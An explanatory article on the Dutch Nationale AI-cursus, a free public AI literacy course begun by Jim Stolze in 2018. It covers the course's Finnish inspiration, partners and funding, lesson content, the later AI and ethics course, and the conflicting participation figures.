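# The Dutch Nationale AI-cursus: how Jim Stolze's free public AI course was created and received

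## How did a newspaper column become a national AI course?

The Nationale AI-cursus ("National AI Course") is a free online course in Dutch that explains the basics of artificial intelligence (AI) to the general public. The technology entrepreneur Jim Stolze called for it in a newspaper column in May 2018. Sign-up opened that December, and the lessons went online in January 2019. The course consists of short units called tracks, and people who finish all of them receive a certificate. Stolze and his partners followed the example of Elements of AI, a Finnish course for the general public, and adopted its goal of reaching 1% of the population, which in the Netherlands is about 170,000 people.

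In the launch announcement, reported by the Dutch IT magazine Computable, Stolze argued that everyone in the Netherlands has an opinion about AI but few people have read up on it, and that a basic course would let them join the discussion well informed. The aim of such courses is now called AI literacy, which means understanding AI well enough to use it, question it and take part in public debate about it. In April 2025 Computable looked back on Stolze's argument as an early plea for organising AI literacy nationally. By then employers faced a legal duty under the European Union's AI Act to make staff who work with AI systems AI-literate, which covered social, ethical and practical questions as well as the technology.

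### The entrepreneur and his interests

Stolze came to AI from a background in communication. He studied applied linguistics at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, co-founded an advertising agency where he spent twelve years, and earned a business degree, according to a biography printed beside an interview in the Amsterdam newspaper Het Parool (Hoebe, 2019). In 2009 he founded TEDxAmsterdam, a local offshoot of the American TED conferences, and from 2016 he headed Aigency, a company that develops AI systems for clients. He also wrote a column for the Dutch business daily Het Financieele Dagblad.

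Stolze had a commercial interest in AI through Aigency, the company he founded. The nexxworks speaker profile *Jim Stolze* lists the brewer Heineken, the City of Amsterdam and the Ministry of Health among the organisations for which he built AI systems. A public comfortable with AI is a better market for such a company, and a course directed by its founder could easily have overemphasised the technology's benefits. The launch announcement openly identified him as Aigency's founder, and the company does not appear among the course's partners.

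The reasons he gave Hoebe were civic. He said people know AI mainly from Hollywood films about robots with bad intentions, while the real change is partly invisible because few people know the mathematics behind it. He wanted his fourteen-year-old son to be able to look at AI critically, and he considered the subject too important to leave to technicians. He also wanted to reassure people that AI is nothing to be afraid of. That is somewhat at odds with encouraging a critical view, since someone who learns to question AI may well become more worried about it.

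### The Finnish example

Elements of AI, a course made by the University of Helsinki and the Finnish technology company Reaktor, opened in May 2018. Anyone could take its six parts for free and without applying, as The Next Web reported in *Here's a free AI class that'll prepare you for the robot takeover* (2018). Participants earned a certificate, and students at Finnish universities could also get a few credits.

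Teemu Roos, the Helsinki computer scientist who led the teaching, thought that reckless optimists and prophets of doom were the loudest voices on AI. "We don't need buzzwords or dystopias," he said in the University of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence needs people*. He thought people needed a careful understanding of the possibilities. In his example of job advertisements, a system that learns from women's past clicks may stop suggesting well-paid vacancies to them, making those jobs harder for women to find. Roos traced the effect to discrimination that already exists in society, which the algorithm picks up from its data. Following that explanation takes a rough idea of how such a system learns, but no programming skills.

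Finland also had an economic motive. According to the Tec de Monterrey article *Finland is becoming a leader in AI, here's why*, the country lacked the resources to compete with China or the United States in developing AI, so it aimed to lead in applying it. The plan was to teach the basics to 55,000 people, or 1% of the population. Between May and December 2018, the course attracted 10,500 people worldwide, including 6,300 from Finland. A Finnish-language version came out by November.

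### From column to course

Stolze's column appeared in the same month as the Finnish course. Leiden University's *Leiden scientists working on public course on artificial intelligence* described it as just an idea, that it would be good to inform the Dutch public about AI through an online course and get people thinking. Computable described a more direct appeal, in which Stolze urged organisations to come together for a Dutch counterpart to Elements of AI. Many people replied, particularly scientists who wanted to contribute, and Stolze said he had not expected so much enthusiasm. This story comes from people inside the project, who had reason to present it favourably, but the launch line-up supports it. It included thirteen named experts, twelve from universities or university institutes and one from the consultancy Deloitte.

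Stolze invited the scientists to join and coordinated the work. Elephant Road, one of the course's three initiators, built the online course, and Entropy, in *Free Dutch AI course*, names the company's Iris Koolen as the developer. Koolen expected AI to have a bigger impact than the computer and the internet, and found that the subject was still a mystery to many people. The team had access to the Finnish material, which it considered too theoretical and text-heavy, and adapted it for a Dutch audience. By July 2021 the Netherlands AI Coalition, a partnership of companies, public bodies and research institutions, was offering the original Finnish course, Elements of AI, in the Netherlands, as Tilburg University announced in *Free course on basic AI knowledge by NL AI Coalition* (2021).

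Leiden University said the course took six months from invitation to completion. Sign-up opened in December, about seven months after the column appeared in May, and the first lessons followed about a month later, so the six months probably began once the team had formed. Either way, this was quick for a project that depended on volunteers at half a dozen institutions.

One of those volunteers, the Leiden legal scholar Marlies van Eck, studies how government uses AI. She took part because she wanted to bring together lawyers and technologists, who in her experience "speak completely different languages". She worried that linked government systems sort citizens into very broad categories and then use those categories for important decisions about benefits, care allowances and property values. People often land in the wrong category or fit none of them.

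A survey from the same period suggests that many Dutch people shared this kind of worry. The polling firm Kantar Public completed *Nederlanders over Artificiële Intelligentie* ("The Dutch on Artificial Intelligence") in October 2018, and the Dutch government's AI strategy of October 2019, the *Strategisch Actieplan voor Artificiële Intelligentie*, summarises the results. Citizens and business owners saw opportunities for AI, for instance in improving safety and health care, but had many doubts about whether some applications, such as personalised advertising, were acceptable. On safeguards, they worried about privacy, wrong decisions based on incorrect data, mistakes that nobody could correct any more, and people in special circumstances being overlooked.

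That fits Stolze's picture of the public only in part. The concerns in the government's summary are administrative, about files, errors and exceptions, and do not include Hollywood's malicious robots. They are close to what Van Eck wanted to teach. The respondents may not have been able to explain an algorithm, but they seem to have had a fair sense of where one could hurt them. A course that only soothed fears would have missed much of what bothered them. The summary gives no percentages for these answers, so it does not show how widespread each worry was, or whether people hoped for more from AI than they feared.

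### Who took part

The course had twenty-nine names attached to it by the time it launched. The announcement, which Amsterdam Science Park reproduced in *National ai course launched* (2019), listed them in three groups.

| Role | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Initiators | AI for Good, ICAI, Elephant Road |
| Co-creators | Universities and their institutes: University of Amsterdam, University of Helsinki, Radboud University, eLaw (Leiden), Design for Values (Delft). Companies and others: Rabobank, Ahold Delhaize, Wolters Kluwer, Deloitte, Pon, FME/UPgrade NL |
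| Supporters | Brainport Eindhoven, Capgemini, Cor Wit Fonds, Denk Producties, ECP, Intel, Level V, LEWIS, RMMBR, RADIO, Samsung, Stichting GO Fonds, VNO-NCW MKB Nederland, Vogin, Zadkine |

The Innovation Center for Artificial Intelligence (ICAI) is a Dutch research network in which scientists work with outside partners such as the Dutch police, who set up their AI laboratory within it. The co-creators included the supermarket group Ahold Delhaize, the bank Rabobank and the Finnish university that had made the original course. Among the supporters were VNO-NCW and MKB-Nederland, which represent Dutch employers, and RADIO, the academy where the Ministry of the Interior trains civil servants in digital subjects. "National" described the audience more than the sponsor, since the idea came from a private individual and central government's only visible role at the launch was through RADIO, one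 of fifteen supporters.

The organisations used these labels loosely. In a heading above the list, Computable counted Rabobank, the University of Amsterdam and Samsung among the initiators. Delft Design for Values, in *DDfV Researchers Contribute to Dutch National AI Course* (2019), said the co-creators had made the programme possible, a phrase Amsterdam Science Park used only for the supporters. The labels are therefore not a reliable guide to who gave money, who gave staff time and who lent only a name.

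AI for Good is the most obscure of the three initiators, because the partners listed it without describing it. Elephant Road built the course and ICAI had the research network, so AI for Good may have been the name under which Stolze himself took part, but that is a guess. The SIDN Fund, a Dutch fund for internet projects that also backed the course, used the same phrase for a category of grants. It made responsible AI its theme for 2018, and its evaluation of the years 2018 to 2020 counted sixteen "AI for Good" projects under that theme, meaning projects that develop AI specifically to serve the public interest. Nothing ties that category to the initiator. The course's later history doesn't settle the matter either, since HKU, the arts university in Utrecht, names a foundation called Stichting Lowercase as the body that builds the course now.

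### Who paid

Leiden University gave the fullest account of how the course was funded. It said the SIDN Fund was willing to invest in the infrastructure, other backers paid for various parts, and the scientists worked for free. The university did not name the other backers or give any amounts, and the organisers announced no total budget at the launch.

Around the time of the launch, the fund's ordinary grants offered up to €10,000 for a promising idea and up to €75,000 to develop a proven one further, according to a notice from the Dutch creative-industries network, CLICKNL's *Call*. In 2018 the fund divided about €1.47 million among 39 projects, an average of just under €38,000 each. If the course received a grant of the usual kind, the fund's share was modest, and corporate partners and unpaid academics contributed much of the rest. The launch announcement does not list the fund in any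 of its three groups. Perhaps the fund joined too late to be included, or perhaps the organisers counted it under eLaw, the Leiden centre for law and digital technology, with which it shared a leading figure.

That figure was Valerie Frissen. SIDN fonds' *Jaarverslaggeving over 2019* records that she had directed the SIDN Fund since September 2014 and also held a part-time chair at eLaw named after SIDN. SIDN manages the .nl internet domain, and it set up and finances the fund. Frissen contributed her expertise in the ethics of technology to the course, which her fund supported and her university centre, eLaw, co-created.

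Several facts make the conflict of interest less serious. At the fund, an advisory council assesses applications and the board makes the final decisions, while the director runs daily affairs. Frissen, like the other scientists, received no pay for the course, and Leiden University mentioned both of her roles in the same paragraph, so they were not hidden. A judgement would depend on whether she stayed out of the decision on this grant, which the university did not mention.

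### When it opened, and for how many

Accounts of the launch date differ. Computable reported that the course had been available since 21 December 2018, but also that the makers were still developing and testing the lessons, which people could follow from January. Amsterdam Science Park placed the launch "just before Christmas", Delft Design for Values placed it in January 2019, and Leiden University wrote that people had been able to register since January. The simplest explanation is that the organisers announced the course and opened sign-up on 21 December, then put the lessons online in January.

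Stolze later gave the year as 2017, in SIDN's *Creators of the National AI Course launch new course on AI*. He was speaking at the launch of a follow-up course on AI and ethics, which the University of Amsterdam's *New national AI and Ethics course* (2022) dates to 20 September 2022. He must have misremembered, because the Finnish course that inspired the Dutch one did not exist in 2017.

Stolze and his partners took both the idea and the target, 1% of the population, from Finland. In *After a Finnish example, a National AI course aims at 1%*, Brouwers puts the Dutch target at about 170,000 people, three times Finland's 55,000. Early in 2019, Leiden University reported that Finland had reached its 1%. That is hard to reconcile with Tec de Monterrey's figure of 6,300 Finns by December 2018, about a ninth of the target. They could both be right if numbers rose sharply once Finns could take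 the course in their own language, or if one count covered everyone who had signed up and the other only those who had finished.

The Dutch target was ambiguous in the same way. The organisers hoped to "reach" 1% of the population, which Leiden University took to mean 170,000 participants. Neither specified whether a person who registered, watched one video and never came back would count. At the launch, Stolze also said that with so many organisations behind the course, he and his partners would probably manage to acquaint everyone in the Netherlands with AI.

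## What does the course teach?

The launch announcement listed eight tracks, which Amsterdam Science Park gave in this order:

1. A first tour of the world of AI
2. What AI is
3. Whether search engines count as AI
4. Machine learning
5. Deep learning
6. AI in everyday life
7. AI and the rules
8. How work will change

The first five tracks deal mainly with the technology and the last three with its effects on people. Leiden University counted ten tracks of about half an hour each. The makers were revising the course in response to participants' comments, so they may have split or added tracks after the launch. The official estimate of four to five hours fits either count. In March 2019, however, Stolze told Hoebe in the Het Parool interview that some people took eight hours and had really read all the texts and answered the questions. Anyone who finished in four hours had probably skimmed.

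The lessons mix short texts, filmed interviews with experts and quizzes, and people can follow them on a phone. The Dutch team had found the Finnish original, Elements of AI, too theoretical and wordy, so it used more animations and interviews. The original's opening chapter gives an idea of what the team objected to. A learner's notes on it, *Elements of AI Part 1 Chapter 1. What is AI?* (2023), cover topics from self-driving cars to philosophy. The chapter introduces the Turing test, which a computer passes if a questioner cannot tell its written answers from a human's. It also presents the philosopher John Searle's objection that someone who knows no Chinese could answer Chinese notes by following a manual, so correct answers do not prove understanding. In one exercise, readers draw a diagram of how AI, machine learning and data science overlap. None of this requires mathematics, but it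 is very abstract for someone who only wants to know why Facebook shows them certain posts.

### What counts as AI

In one of the course's videos, people who have a rough idea of what AI is struggle to define it quickly. Leiden University added that even experts do not entirely agree on a definition. The course defines an AI system as one that carries out tasks in complex surroundings without a user constantly steering it, and that gets better at them by learning from experience, as people do.

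*AI and Generative Models*, online course material from Aalto University in Finland, uses a thermostat and a tic-tac-toe program to show how hard it is to decide what counts as AI. The thermostat responds to temperature, and the program makes good moves by following fixed instructions. The Dutch definition easily excludes both, because neither copes with complex surroundings or learns.

The definition excludes a chess program with hand-written rules if it plays its thousandth game exactly as it played its first, even if it can beat strong human players. Many computer scientists would object, since their field spent decades on such programs. The Finnish course treats machine learning as only one subfield of AI and also counts planning a route from A to B as an AI technique.

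To show Hoebe that AI was already part of everyday life, Stolze gave the example of a navigation system that changes the route when he turns left instead of right. Changing the route is not learning, since the system could respond the same way to the same mistake the next day. The system fits the definition only if it also learns from something, such as past traffic.

The wording is less clear about systems that stop learning before they are released. Many image-recognition programs learn from a large set of examples and then stay the same in use. They qualify if "experience" includes that training, but not if they have to keep improving after release. The same doubt applies to chatbots.

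The course's definition of AI leaves out systems that don't learn, and for public debate the most awkward omission is in government. An agency can put people in the wrong category by applying fixed rules to linked files. Someone who took the definition literally might conclude that such a case had nothing to do with AI. The definition fits typical examples well, but it is a poor way to decide which systems deserve scrutiny.

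The title of the third track, on search engines, offers another test. A search engine passes only if it adjusts its ranking to what people click, rather than ranking pages by a fixed formula. The makers' answer was probably yes. *Handleiding voor de leerkracht* (Krul and Corver, 2019), a teacher's guide to a lesson made with the course's support, gives Google's search engine as a good example of machine learning. The guide belongs to the junior edition, which has five modules, mainly for 13- to 15-year-olds, according to *Vlogger Enzo Knol, teacher for a day during “Greatest AI lesson”* by KPN, a Dutch telecoms company that was a partner in that edition.

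### From the laundry to deep learning

Stolze told Hoebe that participants learn about the large amounts of data, computing power and algorithms that make AI possible. He thought people could picture the first two, but most did not really know what an algorithm was. The course explains the term with an animation called *Een kind kan de was doen* ("A child can do the laundry"), a Dutch expression for something very easy.

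The animation treats doing the laundry as a plan with steps. You check whether you have coloured laundry, then work out how much washing powder the load needs and whether you have to buy more. An algorithm is a plan like this, written so that a computer can carry it out. The example makes the word less intimidating. It also shows that an algorithm doesn't have to be intelligent, because a machine that only followed the laundry plan would not be AI by the course's definition.

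Krul and Corver extended the idea for schools. Pupils write an algorithm for making a glass of lemonade, and then the teacher asks what happens if the lemonade runs out or the glass breaks. Each mishap needs extra steps, so the plan soon becomes complicated. The exercise shows a weakness of hand-written instructions, which is that their author has to anticipate every situation.

Machine learning is a way around that problem, and Stolze's example was Spotify. The service keeps track of the songs someone plays and sometimes offers one the listener did not choose. The computer learns from whether the listener likes the song or clicks it away, and can adjust its next suggestion, so nobody has to write rules for each listener's taste.

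The example also hints at how such a system goes wrong, although Stolze did not take it that far. A skipped song may mean that the listener dislikes it, that they have heard it too often this week, or that a child has the phone. The system records what people do and has to infer why, and with music a wrong inference wastes a few seconds.

In the school lesson, Krul and Corver used Netflix to introduce another drawback, the filter bubble. Netflix is unlikely to suggest a romantic film to someone who has watched three horror films, which is fairly harmless. But the same mechanism on Facebook and news sites can leave people seeing only information that matches their own views. The launch announcement included a similar question about how to stop algorithms from making everything the same.

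Deep learning is a kind of machine learning that passes information through many layers of calculation. Krul and Corver told pupils that it was inspired by the structure of the brain and can handle much more data, and more complicated data, than other machine learning. Their example was a computer that checks people's eyes for disease and can find patterns that trained humans would very probably miss. To get a feel for the layers, pupils work in pairs. One names an object, both silently write down what it brings to mind, and then they compare answers.

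This is vivid, but it makes the technology seem both more human and more reliable than it is. The guide describes systems as learning in essentially the same way as people, yet also mentions that they may scan millions of images, far more than a child needs to recognise a bicycle. It also describes deep learning's predictions as almost always right. Teenagers who remembered only that sentence would be badly prepared for legal scholars' warnings in the adult course. The adult lessons may have been more careful, since their experts included university machine-learning researchers such as Max Welling of the University of Amsterdam.

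### Daily life and the law

Stolze wanted people to notice AI in ordinary things. In the launch text, he cited cars that almost drive themselves and Facebook's news feed, and predicted that anything with a plug could eventually become a self-learning system. Leiden University reported that the course covers the history of AI, the many places people encounter it, and its advantages and disadvantages.

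Van Eck gives the clearest account of the disadvantages. She developed the part about the importance of law, and especially about government, and brought in two experts for it, one in law and technology and one in constitutional and administrative law who knew nothing about AI. The likely candidates, both on the list of experts that Computable published, are Mireille Hildebrandt of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, who writes about law and technology, and Roel Schutgens of Radboud University, a constitutional lawyer. Including someone who knew nothing about AI was sensible, because that person could ask the questions a participant would ask.

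Van Eck argues that AI compares a person with existing information, which is always about the past, while individuals and society keep changing. For example, if someone lost their job last month and a system assesses them on last year's income, it puts them in the wrong category even if the data is accurate.

Van Eck then connects this with the legal principle that the government should treat equal cases equally and unequal cases unequally. Very broad categories break the second half of that rule because they lead the government to treat people in different circumstances alike. A more accurate system would reduce the problem but not remove it, since some people fit no category. Van Eck accepts that turning a person into data points may be good enough for some tasks. She recommends Harry Mulisch's novel *De aanslag* ("The Assault") to anyone who thinks it is enough for everything. In the novel,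 the German occupiers kill a boy's family because a dead collaborator lies in front of the family's house, and the full story of how the body got there comes out only decades later.

This is more demanding than the laundry example. It is also useful to participants, because if they get a strange decision about a benefit, they can ask which category they were put in and on the basis of what information.

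### Fear, work and control

Stolze's own message was more cheerful. He hoped to correct the frightening picture of AI that people got from films, and he was just as reassuring about jobs, the subject of the final track.

He expected work to change with AI much as it had over the previous twenty or thirty years. Bookkeepers, for example, used to draw up financial statements by hand and kept getting new tools. AI would take over the "boring, stupid" tasks, such as looking up information in one system and entering it in another. People could then spend their time on something else, and he doubted that copying data made good use of anyone's talents.

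That is plausible for a bookkeeper who has other work to do, but less comforting for someone who is paid to copy data all day. Stolze did not tell Hoebe what would happen to such a person. Not all of his partners expected such gradual change. When KPN announced the junior edition, it cited a forecast that a large majority of the jobs of 2030 did not yet exist. It also had a booth where employees could see what percentage of their work robots might take over. By spring 2025, Computable was reporting on Stolze's newer teaching alongside a World Economic Forum finding that 39% of current skills would lose their relevance within five years. Such forecasts are shaky, but they describe faster change than a new bookkeeping tool every few years.

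Stolze borrowed the slogan "With machines more human" from Catholijn Jonker, a computer scientist at Delft, for his optimistic prediction of what AI would do for workers. Jonker's own contribution to the course was about what developers have to get right first. According to Delft Design for Values, she explained how they should make AI that works together with people, so that the two achieve more than either could alone, and she considered it crucial that they take norms and values into account. The same software could relieve an employee of dull work or leave them checking its output all day, depending on how a company designs and uses it.

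The course also teaches the risks of AI. The launch announcement included questions about who is responsible for AI and how to keep algorithms from increasing inequality. Leiden University mentioned privacy and ethics among the disadvantages that the course covers, and Van Eck discussed wrong predictions. These are all harms that organisations can cause with fairly ordinary systems, and they were a reasonable priority for a Dutch audience in 2019.

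Neither the track titles in the published outline nor the questions in the announcement mention loss of human control over AI, meaning systems that people can no longer correct or stop. The experts may still have discussed it, since a title such as "AI and the rules" could cover a great deal. KPN did mention the fear that robots might take over the whole world, but as an example of the worries that surround a misunderstood technology. The Finnish course was more explicit, and its opening chapter described AI that can handle any intellectual task as science fiction and as a goal that researchers had all but abandoned. That judgement is now outdated, since leading AI companies openly work towards such systems. It is unclear whether the Dutch team kept the passage.

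### The course on AI and ethics

Computable reported that participants' evaluations of the basic course mentioned fears that algorithms might discriminate or that consumers might suffer because of their own data. Stolze told SIDN that participants also asked how anyone could be sure that companies and governments were using AI responsibly. He took these concerns to professors and other experts, and together they made the AI and Ethics course, which opened in September 2022. Unlike the basic course, it did not build on the Finnish material.

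Stolze sounded more worried than in 2019. He mentioned recent privacy violations by technology companies and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. He said it was high time that everyone understood how AI works and which dilemmas it raises.

SIDN described ten sections built around dilemmas. Computable listed nine chapters, each with its own expert:

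| Chapter | Expert |
|---|---|
| What is ethics? | Katleen Gabriels |
| The internet isn't broken yet | Mieke van Heesewijk |
| The problem with Facebook | José van Dijck |
| Artificial inequality | Sennay Ghebreab |
| Deepfakes and disinformation | Sander Duivestein |
| Applying for a job with a robot | Quirine Eijkman |
| AI and democracy | Reijer Passchier |
| You do have something to hide! | Merel Koning |
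| Ethics on the drawing board | Jeroen van den Hoven |

Van Heesewijk, who taught a chapter about the internet, was programme manager at the SIDN Fund, which helped pay for the course.

The lessons begin by asking participants to make a choice, such as whether to share their Netflix password with a friend, which is against the rules but very common. That question hardly involves AI and is probably meant as an easy start. A harder one is how they would feel about a robot assessing their CV. An expert then sets out the considerations, and participants can later see what others chose. Eijkman, who worked at the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, explains the risks of recruitment algorithms, while Van Dijck looks critically at people's dependence on platforms such as Facebook.

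Stolze compared the result to a philosophy course that raises as many questions as it answers. People who had asked how to be sure that governments behave responsibly may have hoped for clearer answers. Still, the method suits the subject, because making a decision first forces people to notice what they value, which is hard to do while listening to a professor.

Passchier's chapter comes closest to answering the question about government. In Leiden University's *Free course on AI and Ethics* (2022), he argued that AI upsets the balance between the branches of the state. The executive uses most of the AI, and has the expertise and the money to hire consultants. Judges have much less of both, and parliament has hardly any. This makes it harder for them to check the executive and increases the risk of policy errors and arbitrary treatment. He gave the benefits scandal as an example.

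Van Eck showed how a system can misjudge a person, and Passchier explained why the institutions that should correct the mistake may fail to notice it. He did not think it was possible to return to using less AI, and he wanted the judiciary to use more of it. That would help judges keep up, but it might also make them dependent on systems they do not understand. He recommended the course to judges and members of parliament as well, because they often lack the knowledge to ask the right questions.

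Van den Hoven, a Delft professor who had also appeared in the basic course, focuses on an earlier stage, when engineers design a system. At the launch he told Computable that fairness has some twenty definitions, and that computer scientists are not trained to choose between them. The designer of a recruitment system, for example, could aim to select the same share of men and women, or to make equally few mistakes about each group, and a system that meets one aim can fail the other. Technical methods such as blurring faces in photographs can protect privacy, but someone must first decide what to protect.

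### The basic course in 2026

The basic course is still available, and HKU (2026) recommends it to its staff and students along with AI and Ethics and an edition for the creative industries. *De Nationale AI-Cursus*, a listing by Waag, the Amsterdam institute for technology and society, describes the basic course as an introduction to algorithms, machine learning, ethics and the effects of AI on society. Waag recommends it to people who work with clients. The aim is for them to be able to explain what is probably happening when a municipality or the benefits agency UWV scores someone with an algorithm, and what rights that person has, which is Van Eck's subject.

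Waag estimates that the course takes ten to fifteen hours, two or three times the original figure. The makers may have added material, or Waag may have counted AI and Ethics as well.

Neither organisation's short description of the basic course mentions generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images, though the lessons may well cover it. HKU does point its readers to other institutions' lessons on using language models in education. Stolze covered generative AI in *50 Dagen AI* ("50 Days of AI"), a campaign he ran in the spring of 2025 with a new video every day on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. Some videos were for beginners and others had tips for advanced users, and participants could try out prompts, the instructions that people type into a chatbot. The campaign got people to use AI themselves, whereas the 2019 course had mostly prepared them for AI that others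 use on them.

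## How many people took the course?

The highest published figure is more than 500,000 people, about three times the original target of 170,000. But the counts measure different things, and two from September 2022 differ by a factor of ten.

| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 6,000 | People who had registered | Leiden University |
| February 2019 | 600 | People who had finished | Leiden University |
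| 16 March 2019 | 7,000 | People who had taken part | Hoebe |
| October 2020 | Over 170,000 | People who had successfully completed the course | Computable |
| September 2022 | Over 300,000 | Citizens "reached" | Computable |
| September 2022 | Over 30,000 | People who had "done the course" | SIDN |
| October 2022 | Over 300,000 | People who had taken the course | Leiden University |
| By mid-2026 | Over 500,000 | Participants | Waag |
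| By mid-2026 | Over 500,000 | People reached in the Benelux | nexxworks |

### The first months

Registration means signing up, participation means starting the lessons, and completion means finishing every track, which earns the certificate. Each group is normally smaller than the one before, but there can be exceptions. In the later course on AI and ethics, people could do the first section before logging in with an email address, so someone could take part without registering.

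As of February 2019, one in ten people who had registered had finished the course. At that rate, 170,000 completions would have required 1.7 million registrations, about a tenth of the Dutch population. If 170,000 people had registered, 17,000 would have earned certificates.

The early rate probably understates the share of people who eventually finished. The course had been online for only a few weeks and took careful participants up to eight hours, so many of the 6,000 may still have been taking it. But the first people to sign up for a course like this tend to be the keenest, so later participants may have been less likely to finish.

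Stolze told Hoebe in March that 7,000 people had taken part, but he was probably counting sign-ups, since the number is so close to Leiden's 6,000 registrations. The youngest participant was a 10-year-old girl and the oldest was 81.

### Schools, a queen and a vlogger

The course reached schools in September 2019. FutureNL, a foundation that makes lessons in digital skills, had worked with Stolze's team to develop a free package of five lessons. Pupils learned about algorithms and machine learning, how much data they leave online every day, and what they can do about it. FutureNL told Computable that schools neglect digital skills because they lack time, money or computers, or because the subject looks too complicated.

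Queen Máxima attended the first lesson on 4 September at De Rank, a primary school in the village of Toldijk. She told the children that it was very important to know what AI really is and how it could help them develop their talents, according to DutchReview's *Queen Maxima Promotes Artificial Intelligence Course for Dutch Children*. She was also due to visit a library in nearby Doetinchem to hear how to bring knowledge of AI to as many people as possible. NL Times' *Maxima to launch country's first AI course for kids* (2019) reported that libraries throughout the country would offer both the adult and the junior course from that day.

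DutchReview reported that over 27,000 children had signed up. Shortly before the launch, FutureNL had counted just over a hundred schools. That would be about 270 children per school, far more than most Dutch primary schools have in their top two years, the years the lessons were meant for. Many more schools may have joined over the summer, or the figure may include older pupils. Teachers probably enrolled whole classes, so the figure doesn't show how many children were interested in AI.

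The secondary school version followed on 11 October 2019, with five online modules and a teaching package. KPN reported more than 15,000 enrolments. Stolze and the well-known Dutch YouTuber Enzo Knol opened it with the "Greatest AI Lesson" for 100 students at the Netherlands Institute for Sound and Vision in Hilversum. KPN had announced room for 180, and others could follow the lesson online. Material for colleges that train primary school teachers was due at the end of November.

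Hilde Garssen, KPN's head of personnel, gave a good reason for going through schools. She said in KPN's announcement that some young people find everything digital interesting and pursue it themselves, but a large group does not, and schools did not offer them the subject as standard. A lesson in class also reaches pupils who would never sign up for a voluntary online course, which mostly attracts people who are already curious.

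### Employers and the pandemic

Employers could reach adults in much the same way. By March 2019 several companies wanted to use the course for their staff. Stolze told Hoebe that the supermarket chain Albert Heijn, for example, expected AI to change the world and wanted everyone from the shelf-stackers to the finance director to understand it. Albert Heijn belongs to Ahold Delhaize, one of the course's co-creators.

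In October 2020 Computable published the organisations with the most participants, though without their numbers.

| Group | Organisations with the most participants |
|---|---|
| All companies | NS (railways), KLM (airline) |
| Banks | Rabobank, ING, ABN Amro |
| IT companies | Capgemini, Ordina, Sysqa |
| Consultancies | Deloitte, VKA, PwC |
| Hospitals | Radboud UMC, Amsterdam UMC, UMC Groningen |
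| Central government bodies | Tax authority, police, Rijkswaterstaat (roads and waterways) |
| Ministries | Interior, Justice, Infrastructure |
| Municipalities | Amsterdam, Den Bosch, Rotterdam |

Partners of the course and organisations linked to them did well. Rabobank, Capgemini and Deloitte all supported the launch and led their sectors. Radboud UMC is the teaching hospital of Radboud University, which co-created the course, and the Interior Ministry runs RADIO, one of the supporters. These ties gave the organisations a reason to promote the course to their staff. Den Bosch also finished ahead of Rotterdam, which is several times its size, so how much an employer promoted the course may have mattered more than how many people it employed.

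Neither NS nor KLM was a partner at the launch. Their staff had an unusual amount of time at home in 2020, when the pandemic emptied trains and grounded aircraft, and Computable concluded that many had used it well. Stolze said that people working from home looked for useful material early in the pandemic, when little was available and his course was ready. In 2025 Computable wrote that the course had quickly become common at NS, KLM, ING and Albert Heijn.

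Among central government organisations, the tax authority had the most participants. After the childcare benefits scandal, its staff had more reason than most to learn how algorithms can misjudge people. They also do much of their work at a computer, so an online course is easier for them to take than for police officers on patrol. The ranking does not show which explanation is right, or whether the participants included anyone who decides how the authority uses algorithms.

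The rankings, which Computable presented as a picture of digital skills in government and business, are a poor measure of those skills. Large employers have an advantage in any list of raw numbers, and an organisation whose staff already understood AI might have enrolled nobody.

The reported total rose from 7,000 in March 2019 to 170,000 in October 2020, an average of about 8,600 people a month. The course had attracted its first 7,000 in roughly the two months after the lessons went online. Stolze attributed the growth to the support of Queen Máxima, Enzo Knol, the twelve professors and business leaders, and to the pandemic. He said this as the organisers prepared to celebrate, when thanking supporters is customary, and without monthly figures there is no way to tell how much each factor contributed. Máxima and Knol appeared mainly on behalf of the school versions, so their effect on adults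 would have come through publicity.

### Did 170,000 people finish?

On 9 October 2020 the organisers celebrated reaching 1% of the population with what they called the largest diploma ceremony ever. The virtual ceremony was broadcast live from the institute in Hilversum where Knol had taught a year earlier. Stolze said that in 2018 he would not have dared to dream of reaching 1% within two years.

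Computable wrote that more than 170,000 citizens had successfully completed the course, but later in the same report it used that number for all the participants invited to the ceremony. Stolze spoke of having "reached" 1%.

The later figures make 170,000 completions hard to believe. Even if all 300,000 people counted in 2022 had signed up by October 2020, 57% of them would have had to finish by the date of the ceremony, compared with 10% in February 2019. Many of the 300,000 must have joined after the ceremony, so the actual rate would have had to be even higher. Free online courses usually lose most of their participants because people can leave without penalty.

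Employers and schools could have pushed the completion rate up. Employees are more likely to finish a course if their manager asks about it, and pupils who follow one in class have little choice. KPN wrote that everyone who took the secondary school course received a certificate. If the organisers counted the junior editions, and if the 27,000 and 15,000 enrolments did not overlap, schools could account for up to 42,000 completions, about a quarter of the total, which would still leave about 128,000 adults.

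A Flemish version, made with Samsung, may have added to the total. The Belgian edition of Computable reported that it attracted 10,000 people in its first months, and that the target was 110,000 Belgians once a French version was ready. But people in Flanders should not count towards 1% of the Dutch population, and 10,000 would make little difference anyway.

Most likely, about 170,000 people had signed up or started, and "completed" was a loose description encouraged by the idea of a giant graduation. If so, the organisers met their target, since they had only promised to reach 1%. They may well have had exact figures for each stage. Stolze told SIDN in 2022 that his team would email everyone who had done the basic course about its successor, so they kept a list of addresses. They do not appear to have published a breakdown.

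### Thirty thousand or three hundred thousand?

In the same interview with SIDN, Stolze was quoted as saying that "more than thirty thousand people have done the course". That cannot be the total number of participants unless the 170,000 celebrated two years earlier was far too high. Computable reported more than 300,000 participants on the day the ethics course opened, and Leiden University repeated that figure the following month.

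The figure of thirty thousand in the quotation is probably a mistake for three hundred thousand. If Stolze gave the interview in Dutch, a translator could have mistranslated *driehonderdduizend* (three hundred thousand). The quotation also gives the wrong starting year, so nobody seems to have checked it carefully.

Stolze could also have been counting only people who finished the course, while Computable and Leiden counted everyone who took part. The completion rate in February 2019 was 10%, and if that rate had held, 300,000 participants would have produced about 30,000 graduates. But Stolze mentioned the number to explain why participants had raised so many new questions, and he said nothing about certificates, so a lost zero is still the better explanation.

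### From 1% to 5%

At the time of the ceremony, Stolze set a new target of 5% of the population, or about 850,000 people. He told Computable that KPN, Samsung and Philips had encouraged him to continue. He planned to attract people with new material on AI in practice and on ethics. KLM would promote the course through the entertainment system on its intercontinental flights.

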